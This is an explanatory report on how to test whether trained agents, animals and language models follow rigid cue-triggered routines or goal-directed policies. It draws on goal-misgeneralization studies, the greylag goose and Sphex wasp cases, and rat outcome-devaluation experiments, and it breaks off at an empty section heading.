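# Rigid stimulus-triggered routines in trained agents and how to detect them

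## What a rigid routine is, and how a test can reveal one

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a rat in a test box, a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, and a language model (a program that learns to predict text) with access to a computer. An agent's policy is the rule, learned or innate, by which it chooses its next action. A policy doesn't have to involve thought. It can be a table that pairs each situation with a response, or a long calculation of what would follow from each possible move.

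Some agents do well with a policy that amounts to a fixed sequence of actions. Such a sequence is a rigid routine if, once a cue has started it, it continues regardless of information that should change it. Someone who enters a familiar door code also follows a fixed sequence, which is fine unless the code changes and the person keeps entering the old one despite a notice on the door giving the new one. Zoologists have an older term, fixed action pattern, for a stereotyped sequence that a particular stimulus triggers and that supposedly runs to completion.

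This report uses a pair of terms from engineering and another from psychology. An open-loop agent follows a fixed sequence of actions without using what it could observe along the way, like a sprinkler on a timer that waters the lawn in the rain. A closed-loop agent chooses each action based on its latest observation, as a sprinkler with a moisture sensor does. In psychology, a habit is a learned action that a cue triggers, regardless of what its result is now worth. A goal-directed action is one the agent chooses for an expected result, so it changes when the result loses its value or no longer follows from the action. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), an account of how brains make decisions, uses much the same two conditions as an experimental criterion. The engineering and psychological distinctions are not equivalent, because an agent can observe its surroundings at every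 step and still act out of habit.

### Why success in training proves little

Training shapes a policy by its results in the situations it encounters during training. Two policies that act the same way in all of those situations earn the same reward, so their record of successes does not distinguish them.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, describe the problem for language models that learn from recorded demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration on a shopping site ends with a purchase. A model can predict that last step by comparing the selected product with what the customer asked for, or by continuing a familiar sequence, since a purchase usually follows once someone has picked all the options. Both methods improve the prediction, so a good fit to the demonstrations doesn't show whether the model uses the customer's request at all.

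An invented example makes the point easier to see. A corridor has seven cells in a row, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. In training the agent always starts in cell 4 and food always lies in cell 7, next to the end wall. Consider four policies:

- A replays "right, right, right, eat".
- B moves right until it meets the wall, then eats.
- C goes to wherever the food is and eats it.
- D does the same as C, but only if the food is worth having.

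In training, all four take three steps to the right and eat, so an observer could watch a thousand trials without finding a difference. A test can then change one thing at a time. It can start the agent in cell 2, move the food to cell 1, or leave the food in cell 7 but make it worthless, after letting the agent find that out, say by a taste that makes it ill.

| Policy | As in training | Start in cell 2 | Food in cell 1 | Food worthless |
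|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | fails: tries to eat in cell 5 | fails: tries to eat in cell 7 | fails: still fetches it |
| B | succeeds | succeeds | fails: tries to eat in cell 7 | fails: still fetches it |
| C | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails: still fetches it |
| D | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds: leaves it |

The new starting cell exposes only A. Moving the food exposes B as well, and making the food worthless exposes C. An experimenter who tried only the new starting cell would have concluded that none of B, C and D was rigid.

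B is hard to classify as simply rigid or flexible. It is a closed-loop policy, because it checks for the wall at every step, and it copes with any starting cell, but it ignores the food. C tracks the food perfectly but ignores what the food is worth. Rigidity is always insensitivity to something in particular, so calling an agent rigid requires saying what it is insensitive to. A test can reveal insensitivity only to whatever it changes. Even D did well only on the three changes tested, and the table doesn't predict what D would do if the controls were reversed so that the command "right" moved the agent left.

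*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws a contrast similar to the corridor example, using a small maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Three policies can solve this maze: one that has memorised the route, one that heads for the goal's original location, and one that finds the goal wherever it is. They behave differently when the maze changes. The first fails if the start is moved, and the second walks competently to the wrong square if the goal is moved.

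They also found something close to B in agents that nobody had designed that way. The agents learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. They could have been heading for the end wall or just going right, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. An agent reached that wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "go right" fitted the behaviour better than "go to the wall".

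### Five things a test can change

A perturbation test changes one condition so that an agent following a rigid routine would act differently from a goal-directed one. The condition can be the value of the result, what the action causes, the physical situation, the stated task, or the feedback the agent receives.

The classic method in psychology is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward worthless after training and checks whether the trained action continues. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version for machines. The experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the result is now worthless. The test then runs without feedback, because otherwise the agent could learn during the test that the old action no longer earns a reward,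 and the experimenter would be measuring how fast it relearns.

This kind of test can mislead if the reward keeps some of its value, because a goal-directed agent will then keep working for it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In the corridor, D would look just like C if the food were only slightly stale. It therefore seems wise to measure separately whether the agent still wants the result before drawing conclusions from its actions.

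An agent can adapt to a change in rewards but fail to adapt to a change in what its actions bring about. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using an experiment that Momennejad and colleagues ran on people in 2017. Participants learned that starting point 1 led through a middle step to $10, and that starting point 2 led through a different middle step to $1. They then relearned only the second half of each path, without seeing the starting points again. For some participants, the two final rewards were swapped. For others, the rewards stayed the same, but each middle step now led to the opposite end. In both conditions, starting point 2 had become the better choice.

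A learner's next choice depends on what it has stored. If it has stored only a value for each starting point, it will choose point 1 in both conditions, because nothing has updated that value. If it has a full model of which step leads where, it can work out the new answer in both. A third kind of learner remembers which end each starting point eventually leads to, but not the steps between. It will switch its choice when the rewards swap but not when the paths do. The participants adapted to both changes, but significantly better to swapped rewards than to swapped paths. Momennejad and colleagues took this as evidence that people combine the full model with remembered endpoints. An agent that passes a devaluation test may therefore still respond rigidly when its actions lead to different outcomes.

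The new starting cell, the moved food and the moved coin are all changes to the physical situation. The experimenter can also make such a change during a task. *MAP* (2026), a paper on agents that explore an environment before acting in it, describes a test that moves the target object at a random step. The agent then has to notice that the object is gone and look for it elsewhere.

The stated task matters mostly for agents that take instructions. With these agents, the experimenter can change only the request and keep the scene the same. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a checkout page, which should place the order if the goal is to buy now but go back to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. The page and history are identical in both cases, so a policy that follows the context and ignores the goal can't be right both times. Guo and colleagues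 built 812 such pairs from simulated household chores, and counted a pair as solved only if the model ranked a suitable action first under each goal. A language model trained on successful demonstrations solved 19.5% of them. Choosing at random would have solved 0.3%, so the model made some use of the goal. But in more than half of its errors it chose the action that was right for the other goal in the pair, as one would expect from a policy that mostly follows the scene.

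Feedback is whatever comes back after an action, such as an error message, an empty drawer or a door that doesn't open. A test can change the feedback and check whether the next action differs. *MAP* records the share of runs in which the agent, after the object has moved, goes to at least one other location instead of repeating invalid actions at the old one. Repetition alone is weak evidence of a rigid routine, since measuring a length several times is good practice if each reading is noisy. It is a loop only if the repeats bring neither new information nor progress. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, when they considered the number of measurements a model takes as a sign of persistence. A model stuck in a loop would score well on this measure, and they acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish habitual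 from deliberate behaviour.

### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Suppose C had failed when the food moved to cell 1. It may disregard where the food is, or it may be unable to move left because it never had to in training. An ability check is a control that rules out the second explanation by showing that the agent can do the changed task. For the corridor, the check could simply reward the agent for walking left in a separate session and see whether it does. A rigid routine is what Schulz and Scheuber call a disposition, which is what a machine does when its abilities are intact, as distinct from an ability, which is what it can do when the situation calls for it.

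Researchers check ability in several ways, some stronger than others. Liu and colleagues replay the environment to confirm that some series of actions would complete the new task. This necessary check shows that the task is feasible, but not that this particular agent could complete it. Everitt and colleagues test ability more directly by giving each model the parts of a task before the whole. Most of their models could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the only job. When the same estimate was the first step of a larger building task, they took fewer measurements and did much worse.

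Guo and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to predict an action's consequence from the model's internal activity before the action took place. On cases where the same action wording had led to different outcomes, the classifier was right more than 97% of the time, compared with 65 to 68% for a network of the same design with random weights. It worked even on a model with no training in the household game. The information about consequences was therefore present in a model that solved fewer than a fifth of the goal pairs. I consider this ability check suggestive but not conclusive, because the model may not be able to act on information that a classifier can extract.

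### Counting persistence

The simplest general measure is the persistence rate, the share of trials in which the agent still takes the old action after a change has made it wrong. Liu and colleagues compute a version of it for language models. They record the action that suited the original task, switch to a task it doesn't suit, and calculate the share of all responses that repeat the old action. If the old action was to select blue and the customer now wants red, each further selection of blue counts as persistence. They also have people check that the old action is wrong for the new task, since repeating it would otherwise be correct.

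The persistence rate means little without an unchanged control condition, in which the agent goes through the same procedure minus the change. Suppose an agent takes the old action in 18 of 20 trials after the change and in 19 of 20 control trials. Its persistence rate is 90%, and the difference of one trial could easily be chance. If the agent can do the changed task, this is good evidence that it is insensitive to the change. A second agent takes the old action in 3 of 20 trials after the change and 19 of 20 control trials, so it clearly responded to the change. A third agent takes the old action in 3 of 20 trials after the change and 4 of 20 control trials. Its persistence rate is also 15%, but it shows no sign of having responded to the change, because it rarely took the old action in the control trials either.

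Schulz and Scheuber point out that a researcher can copy a trained machine exactly and use the copy as the control, whereas an experiment on an animal needs a comparison group of other animals.

A low persistence rate also doesn't mean success. An agent may drop the old action and do something equally useless, so it helps to report how often it acts correctly too. The persistence rate also depends on the denominator. If 20 trials produce 9 old actions, 1 correct one and 10 garbled responses, persistence is 45% of all responses and 90% of the intelligible ones. Liu and colleagues use all responses, which accounts for garbled ones but means that a model's persistence rate can fall because it produces more nonsense.

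Success rates need to be compared with a baseline, because a routine sometimes reaches the target by accident. If the corridor agent starts in cell 2 and the food is in cell 5, policy A takes its three steps and eats, which makes it look flexible. In CoinRun, a character heading for the end of the level may likewise run into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still collected it in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking coins, because a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental successes by calculating how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible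 would still touch it.

Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as one action. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on how habits and goal-directed actions combine, cites an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of responses, each with its own reward. When the experimenters devalued one reward, or broke the link between a sequence and its reward, the individual responses were insensitive to the change, but the rats performed the affected sequence less. The same behavior therefore counts as a habit when measured by individual responses and as goal-directed when measured by whole sequences.

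## Egg-rolling geese and digger wasps

Ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, has long relied on the idea that behaviour comes in discrete units regular enough for an observer to recognise and name. One textbook example is how a greylag goose returns a stray egg to her nest, which Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two of the field's founders, examined in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). Another is a digger wasp that supposedly repeats a useless inspection every time an experimenter provokes her. People often read more into the goose experiment than it shows, and the popular wasp story is wrong because results vary so much between individual wasps.

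### The goose and the missing egg

A goose that sees an egg outside her nest stands up, moves to the edge of the nest, stretches out her neck and places her bill on the far side of the egg. She uses the underside of her bill to roll the egg back under her breast. An egg is lopsided and tends to roll off course, so the goose swings her head from side to side to compensate.

In the key test, the experimenter removes the egg after the goose has started to retrieve it, for instance by pulling a string tied round the egg. According to Barlow (1977), in *How Animals Communicate*, the goose continues the movement as though the egg were still there, much as a robot arm may close its gripper on empty space.

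Lorenz and Tinbergen divided the retrieval into a core movement, the backward pull, and a steering component, or taxis, which swings the egg from side to side. Once the sight of the egg has triggered the pull, the nervous system can produce it without further sensory input. The swings respond to the rolling of the egg, so on this account they should stop if the egg is removed, while the pull continues. A single retrieval would then combine an open-loop pull with closed-loop steering.

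In Lorenz's view, natural selection shaped the goose's pull, because geese that retrieved their eggs left more offspring. The goose doesn't learn it through rewards in her own lifetime, as a rat learns the habit of pressing a lever. In the wild, eggs presumably seldom vanish halfway through a retrieval, so selection had little opportunity to favour geese that stop when one does. The same problem arises in the corridor example, where training trials take the place of generations.

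Cziko, in *The Evolution of Animal Behavior*, objects that an invariant movement would return the egg only if conditions were identical every time. Eggs come to rest at different distances from the nest and the ground is uneven, so the goose has to adjust her movements during each retrieval. Steering accounts for sideways corrections, but not for how she copes with distance or a bump in the ground. Cziko concludes that evolution selects control systems rather than specific movements. These systems keep adjusting an animal's behaviour until it perceives the right result. This doesn't explain the empty retrieval, because a goose controlling the egg's position ought to notice that it had gone.

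Barlow distinguishes between an animal that doesn't need further input once a movement has begun and one that ignores it. The empty retrieval is good evidence that the goose doesn't need the egg to finish the movement. It also shows that she disregards the egg's absence, at least for the short time the pull lasts, but not that she would disregard other input. To test that, an experimenter would have to supply input that calls for a different movement, such as a heavier egg or a ridge in its path, and see whether the pull changed.

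Barlow knew of few cases as clear as the goose, and mentions only two others, the courtship of a butterfly and of a newt. Other animals adjust their movements as they go. A fish called *Badis badis* changes how it pulls out a worm depending on how hard the worm resists. In pilot tests on tame lizards, a researcher held a displaying male on one hand and suddenly brought a rival close on the other. The male usually finished his brief bobbing display, but quite often he broke it off. Barlow suggests that finishing a fast, brief movement may be easier than stopping it, since stopping means working against momentum and carrying on takes little effort. On that reading, a goose that completes one pull without the egg is much less puzzling than an animal that keeps starting again.

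### Fixed, or only typical?

Lorenz thought that a whole class of behaviour worked like the goose's pull. Barlow condenses most of his criteria for a fixed action pattern into six:

- The behaviour looks the same each time.
- An organised network in the central nervous system produces it.
- Once triggered, it runs to completion without further control from the environment.
- It is spontaneous. Performing it makes it less likely to recur soon, while going without it makes it more likely, until the animal may perform it with no apparent stimulus.
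- Much of the variation comes from steering, which is not part of the core pattern.
- It is heritable, and experience has little effect on its form.

Of these properties, only running to completion makes a behaviour a rigid routine. An inherited movement could look identical every time and still stop as soon as circumstances changed. A rigid routine also doesn't have to be innate, although Lorenz himself held that there are no transitional forms between instinctive and learned components of behaviour (Brigandt, 2004, *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*).

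The trigger of a fixed action pattern is a sign stimulus, meaning one or a few features of an object rather than the whole object. A goose will try to retrieve any sufficiently large, rounded object outside her nest, even a doorknob. Tinbergen found a similar effect in the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in the breeding season and attack one another. The males attacked even crude models with a red belly, and if a model was redder than a real male nearby, they attacked the model instead. An exaggerated feature that works better than the natural one is called a supernormal stimulus. When Tinbergen gave nesting geese a choice between an egg and a volleyball, they chose the volleyball.

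A goose that rolls a volleyball shows only that her trigger is coarse. Swapping the object beforehand doesn't test whether she can adjust the movement once it has started. A coarse trigger may also serve her well, since most large round objects beside a goose's nest are eggs.

Barlow objected mainly to the word "fixed". In 1968 he proposed *modal action pattern* instead, because these movements vary around a typical form. A common measure of this variation is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a display lasts 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the coefficient is 20%. In 1959, Dane and colleagues published measurements from films of duck displays, which readers took as confirmation that displays are fixed. But the displays were so brief that their durations could differ only by small amounts. Relative to their length, they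 varied about as much as other biological systems do. Across the studies that Barlow collected, the coefficient was usually between 15 and 35%, and rarely below about 1.5%.

Some of that variation arises because researchers pooled measurements from different animals. In one study of lizards, an estimated 98% of the variation was between individuals and 2% within them. A population can therefore look flexible while each of its members is highly consistent, and Barlow advises researchers to keep each individual's data separate. An animal's movements can also vary without responding to its circumstances. A goose might pull a little faster on some days than on others and still never stop when the egg is missing.

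### How the wasp became famous

Female digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* dig a burrow, paralyse a cricket or similar insect with their sting, and store it underground as fresh food for their larvae. A returning wasp typically leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes down alone, then comes back up and drags it in. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the history of a test in which the experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is underground.

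Most people in cognitive science know the result from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), a popular book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. In Wooldridge's telling, the wasp brings the cricket back to the threshold and goes down to inspect the burrow again. If the experimenter moves the cricket again, she repeats the routine, and on one occasion this happened forty times. This behaviour reminded Wooldridge of a computer calling up stored subroutines whenever certain input conditions appear. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly from 1973 onwards. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he considered the fear that humans are sphexish too, only less obviously, and what that would mean for free will.

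Wooldridge didn't name a source for the anecdote. Keijzer found a nearly identical account in one of Wooldridge's general references, *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which credits the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The same paragraph also reports that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, repeated the test on another species, and that their wasp eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge mentioned neither Fabre nor the Peckhams' result. Readers in computing and philosophy, who mostly knew little about insects, had no obvious way to check the story.

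### What the wasps actually did

Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, did repeat it forty times on one wasp, and he gave up before she did. Other wasps in her colony were just as persistent, and so was the next generation when he returned a year later. He then tried a second colony some distance away. After two or three rounds, the first wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it directly into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in another place, he found a wasp that went into the burrow alone every time. Fabre decided that the persistent wasps were normal and the others were a minority. Keijzer notes that he gave no reason for this, though it suited his belief that insects act from instinct and don't reason.

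The Peckhams tested one American wasp on three days. She dragged her grasshopper in after four rounds on each of the first two days and after seven on the third. She showed no sign of remembering the earlier tests, but three tests of one wasp are too few to be sure.

Later ethologists worked more carefully. In work published in 1941, G. P. Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, got *Ammophila adriaansei*, a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, to repeat the sequence up to twenty times. Eventually the wasp stopped going inside, let go of the caterpillar only for the instant it took to turn round, and dragged it in. Walter Teschner confirmed the maximum of twenty in 1959, but he never got more than three or four repetitions from another species, *Ammophila sabulosa*.

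Baerends and his future wife also showed how much the same insect can take into account. A female *A. adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each one without prey before she restocks it. The researchers gave the wasps artificial plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. After the visit, the wasp adjusted how many more she brought, and the effect could last into the following day. A wasp that repeats one step twenty times can therefore remember the state of several nests, an ability that the displaced-caterpillar test alone would not have revealed.

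Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic version, published in 1985, on 31 great golden digger wasps, the same species the Peckhams studied. Each time a wasp went underground, Brockmann moved the prey to one of fifteen places, in random order, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance and in four directions. In a sixteenth trial, she put the prey back where the wasp had left it. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke out of the sequence and drew the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. In a retest of fourteen wasps, four remained stuck and five broke out. Keijzer gives no outcome for the other five.

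Of Brockmann's wasps, 39% completed the whole series of repetitions, or 55% if we count only the 22 that either completed it or broke out. Neither percentage supports a general claim that *Sphex* wasps can't escape the routine, or that they readily do. The five that stopped searching belong in a separate category, because abandoning the prey ends the repetition without solving the problem.

In Brockmann's final trial, the wasp always drew in prey that lay where she had left it. She was therefore checking its position each time she emerged, so the sequence was not open-loop. The persistent wasps' behaviour fits a simple rule of pulling the prey in if it lies in the right place, and otherwise fetching it back and going down again. Like policy B in the corridor, which checked for a wall at every step, this rule uses fresh observations, but it doesn't depend on how many times the wasp has just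 been inside. The wasps that broke out of the routine responded to something about those earlier rounds, or at least changed their behaviour after them.

### Reasons to go down again

Teschner realised that the wasp's extra visit may have a purpose other than inspecting the burrow. In Wooldridge's version, the visit is pointless because the wasp has only just inspected it. But some wasps use the visit to get into position. They enter head first, turn round inside and come out head first, ready to seize the prey and back into the tunnel with it. To skip the visit, they would have to turn at the entrance instead. A critic could fairly object to calling such a wasp rigid for repeating the visit, because skipping it would require her to invent a new technique.

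The turning explanation doesn't account for all of the results. Some individuals of *A. sabulosa* turn inside the nest and others turn above ground, yet Teschner found the same limit of three or four repetitions in both. *A. adriaansei* turns above ground and still persisted up to twenty times. The explanation does fit the result from a single wasp of another species, which turned inside and went on for fifteen rounds, until it came up too quickly for Teschner to move the caterpillar.

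Brockmann offered a different reason. Prey can easily jam in the tunnel if the wasp pulls it in backwards, so she thought repositioning it and re-entering the nest each time was almost certainly useful. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up. Wasps therefore ordinarily encounter displaced prey, though presumably not prey that an experimenter moves fifteen times in a row.

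The wasp may also be checking for intruders. Fabre once watched a smaller wasp of another genus take over what seemed to be a *Sphex* burrow stocked with crickets, while the apparent owner chased it in vain. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, great golden diggers sometimes share a nest and fight if they meet inside while bringing in prey, so entering an unchecked burrow with a load is risky. Rosenheim (2021) found in *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* that females of another *Ammophila* species cut short their investment in a nest when they detect parasites. These threats give a wasp reason to inspect its burrow, but they don't prove that the brief visit before dragging in the prey is an inspection for enemies.

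A wasp might do well to check the nest every time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visit takes ten seconds and that a jammed cricket or an occupied nest wastes an hour of work. A visit then saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 360 chance of preventing that loss. Even forty visits, which look absurd only because someone keeps moving the cricket, would take under seven minutes. In a natural setting, where prey moves once or twice, a wasp that always checks would lose very little time and would not have to track which checks she could safely skip.

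On sandy slopes, however, caterpillars slide away from the entrance, so the displacement test happens without an experimenter. Teschner watched one wasp there lose her caterpillar six times because she couldn't turn and grab it quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it to a point above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. Then she pulled it in. This is only one observation, but it is hard to reconcile with a sequence that permits no variation. If repetition persists because it does so little harm on level ground, wasps that nest on slopes should stop repeating sooner when an experimenter moves the caterpillar.

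A behaviour can serve a useful function without being goal-directed. A wasp may follow an inherited rule without expecting the visit to achieve anything, and the rule can work well in the conditions that shaped it. A wasp that repeats the routine in an artificial test may therefore be following a sensible policy, and whether that policy is rigid is a separate question.

### A fairer cricket test

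The verdict depends heavily on how many rounds the experimenter runs. Someone who stopped after three would have judged the Peckhams' wasp rigid on all three days. Brockmann stopped after fifteen, so her twelve persistent wasps may include some that would have escaped in a later round. Fabre's forty is likewise only a minimum for that wasp. For each individual, the experimenter should record the number of repetitions before escape and mark any test that the experimenter ended before the animal escaped. A persistence rate alone is not enough, because a wasp that goes down fourteen times and drags the prey in on the fifteenth has a rate of 93% even though she escaped.

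A test also needs many individuals, preferably from several places. Two people who each studied one of Fabre's two colonies would have reached opposite conclusions. His dozens of repetitions on a single wasp are little evidence of how another would behave. Because the colonies differed as groups, five wasps from each of four sites would be stronger evidence than twenty from one site.

The manipulation itself needs to vary too. In another test at the same point in the sequence, while the wasp was underground, Fabre removed the paralysed cricket and put a live one some distance from the hole. The wasp chased it, wrestled it onto its back and stung it three times before getting ready to haul it home. Her next action therefore depended on what she found when she came up. This doesn't show that she understood the situation, because a live cricket may simply have triggered a different routine.

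Another variation would change the burrow instead of moving the prey. If the visit is an inspection, a wasp that finds a pebble or an intruder in the tunnel should deal with it before she fetches the cricket. If she goes down only to turn round, giving her room to turn at the entrance should reduce the number of visits. If she goes down because prey can jam in the tunnel, a wider tunnel or a smaller cricket might also reduce them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, which moving the cricket back another few inches would not reveal.

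People still repeat the simple story despite the evidence against it. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page, presents Fabre's persistent wasp as a clear illustration of innate behaviour and doesn't mention his second colony, though it adds that wasps of a related species vary. Keijzer suggests that the anecdote appeals both to people who think minds are special, who can use it to set insects apart from humans, and to people who think minds are mechanisms, who can use it to argue that humans are machines too.

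Keijzer also proposes a more speculative, psychological reason. In a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally looked alive to people stopped looking alive when the viewers could start the display themselves. The experimenter has similar control in the cricket test, because the wasp repeats its routine each time the cricket is moved. If he is right, the wasp seems like a mere mechanism partly because the experimenter is the one moving the cricket.

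## Rats that press a lever for food they no longer want

A hungry rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food, or because the lever triggers a response that past rewards have strengthened. Watching the rat in training can't show which, because it presses the same lever and earns the same pellets either way. But the rat, unlike the goose, learned its response for a reward, so an experimenter can spoil the reward and see whether the pressing changes.

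### Spoiling the food away from the lever

The standard version of this test comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It has three stages:

1. Training. Hungry rats press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive a second kind that arrives regardless of what they do.
2. Devaluation. Away from the lever, the experimenters make one of the foods repulsive by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea. For the experimental group, this is the food that pressing earned. For the control group, it is the free food.
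3. Test. The rats return to the lever, and pressing now produces no food at all.

In both experiments, rats that had come to dislike the lever food pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it found disgusting. The rats that disliked the lever food must therefore have combined two things they learned on separate occasions, that pressing yields these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. They still pressed the lever some, and the experimenters speculated that this remaining pressing was habit.

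The second food matters because illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the lever food. Both groups were ill, and they differed only in which food they associated with the illness. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the control rats' aversion was about as strong as the experimental rats'.

The rats are tested without food because getting the disgusting pellets would soon teach them to press less, even if pressing were purely a habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, one group of rats given amphetamine kept pressing after the food was devalued when tested without it, but pressed less than controls once the food was back. An experimenter who ran only the second test would have called these rats goal-directed.

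The same study recorded how often the rats looked in the food tray. In the test without food, rats with devalued food visited the tray at 39% of their earlier rate, compared with 109% for the others, whether or not they had received amphetamine. The amphetamine-treated rats had therefore learned to avoid the food, but they still pressed the lever that used to deliver it.

### Does the rat know the food is bad?

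A rat can have an aversion that it hasn't yet discovered. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill from an injection. Only the rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test pressed less. On this account, the rat first forms a latent link between sugar and illness, and learns that it now dislikes sugar only when it next drinks some. If experimenters test it before then, its lever pressing will look like habit even though the rat just hasn't learned that it dislikes the sugar water.

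Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats reduced an action after its reward was paired with illness once, even though they had not tasted the reward again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, to obtain sugar water. Half received the nauseating injection immediately after drinking. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water.

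The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the first action as often as the other group but the second action less often. In a follow-up experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again before the test reduced the first action and did not change the second. A researcher who counted only the first action, and did not let the rats taste the sugar again, would have concluded that they were insensitive to the reward's value.

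### From a hundred rewards to five hundred

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded presses before devaluation and others make 500. In the test without food, the rats trained with 100 presses pressed less if their food had become repulsive, but those trained with 500 did not. Psychologists usually take this to mean that repetition gradually turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

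The number of repetitions can't be the whole explanation, because rats that choose between two actions with different rewards stay sensitive to the value of the food despite extensive training. Adams suggested that an overtrained rat stops representing the particular taste of its food and expects only something good. Such a rat would keep pressing the lever after illness had spoiled the taste. Having two foods to compare might prevent this by keeping the tastes distinct. But Kosaki and Dickinson later found a difference between two groups of rats with similar experience of two foods. Rats that earned one food and received the other for free became insensitive, while rats that earned the two foods with different actions did not.

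Klossek and colleagues tested this in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play cartoon clips. Each of the two butterflies played clips from a different cartoon series. Half of the children always saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the other half saw one at a time. Each group watched about ten clips from each series. The experimenters then showed clips from one series over and over until the children had presumably tired of them, and then let the children touch either butterfly for a minute with no clips playing.

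The children who had chosen during training now favoured the butterfly for the other series. Those who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, even though they had trained for only about six minutes. Both groups went through the same devaluation, so weak devaluation probably doesn't explain the difference. It seems that an agent can become insensitive to a reward's value without much repetition if its training never requires it to compare results.

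A strong cue may have a similar effect. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial as a cue to press. The thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of this training but became insensitive within six.

Rats can also abandon a habit. *Navigation through the complex world* describes a maze in which rats are rewarded for turning left, turning right or alternating between the two, and the rule changes without warning. With practice, the rats stop hesitating at the junction and run nearly the same path each time. After the rule changes, they hesitate and look both ways again, then settle into a new path. Unlike rats in the devaluation test, they get feedback after every turn. So an overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever in that test wouldn't necessarily keep pressing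 forever.

### Stored and computed values

Researchers who build learning programs explain the two kinds of rat by the two methods that the learners in the first section used to value actions. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, while a model-based learner calculates the value from a model of what each action leads to.

Suppose a pellet is worth 10 and every press delivers one. After enough training, the model-free program stores a value of 10 for pressing. The model-based program stores "pressing gives a pellet" and "a pellet is worth 10", and calculates 1 × 10 = 10. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellet worthless. The model-based program changes its second entry to 0 and calculates 1 × 0 = 0, so it has no reason to press. The model-free program hasn't pressed since the pellet changed, so nothing has updated its stored value of 10, and it presses as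 before.

The same arithmetic shows why the test has to withhold food. A standard way to update a stored value is to move it part of the way towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a press that brings a worthless pellet lowers the value of pressing from 10 to 9, the next lowers it to 8.1, and after seven presses it is below 5. In control animals, whose pellets are still worth 10, the value stays at 10. The two groups would soon press at different rates although neither calculates consequences. If no food arrives during the test, the value falls in the same way in both groups, so any difference between them must come from what they knew before the test began. A decline during the test is therefore not in itself a sign of goal-directed behaviour.

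Using stored values takes much less computation than planning. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the computation for one pass of a common planning method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. With 10 actions and 1,000 situations, one pass takes about 10 million steps, while finding the best stored value takes ten comparisons. An agent whose world rarely changes may do well to skip the planning.

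### How an agent can pass and still be rigid

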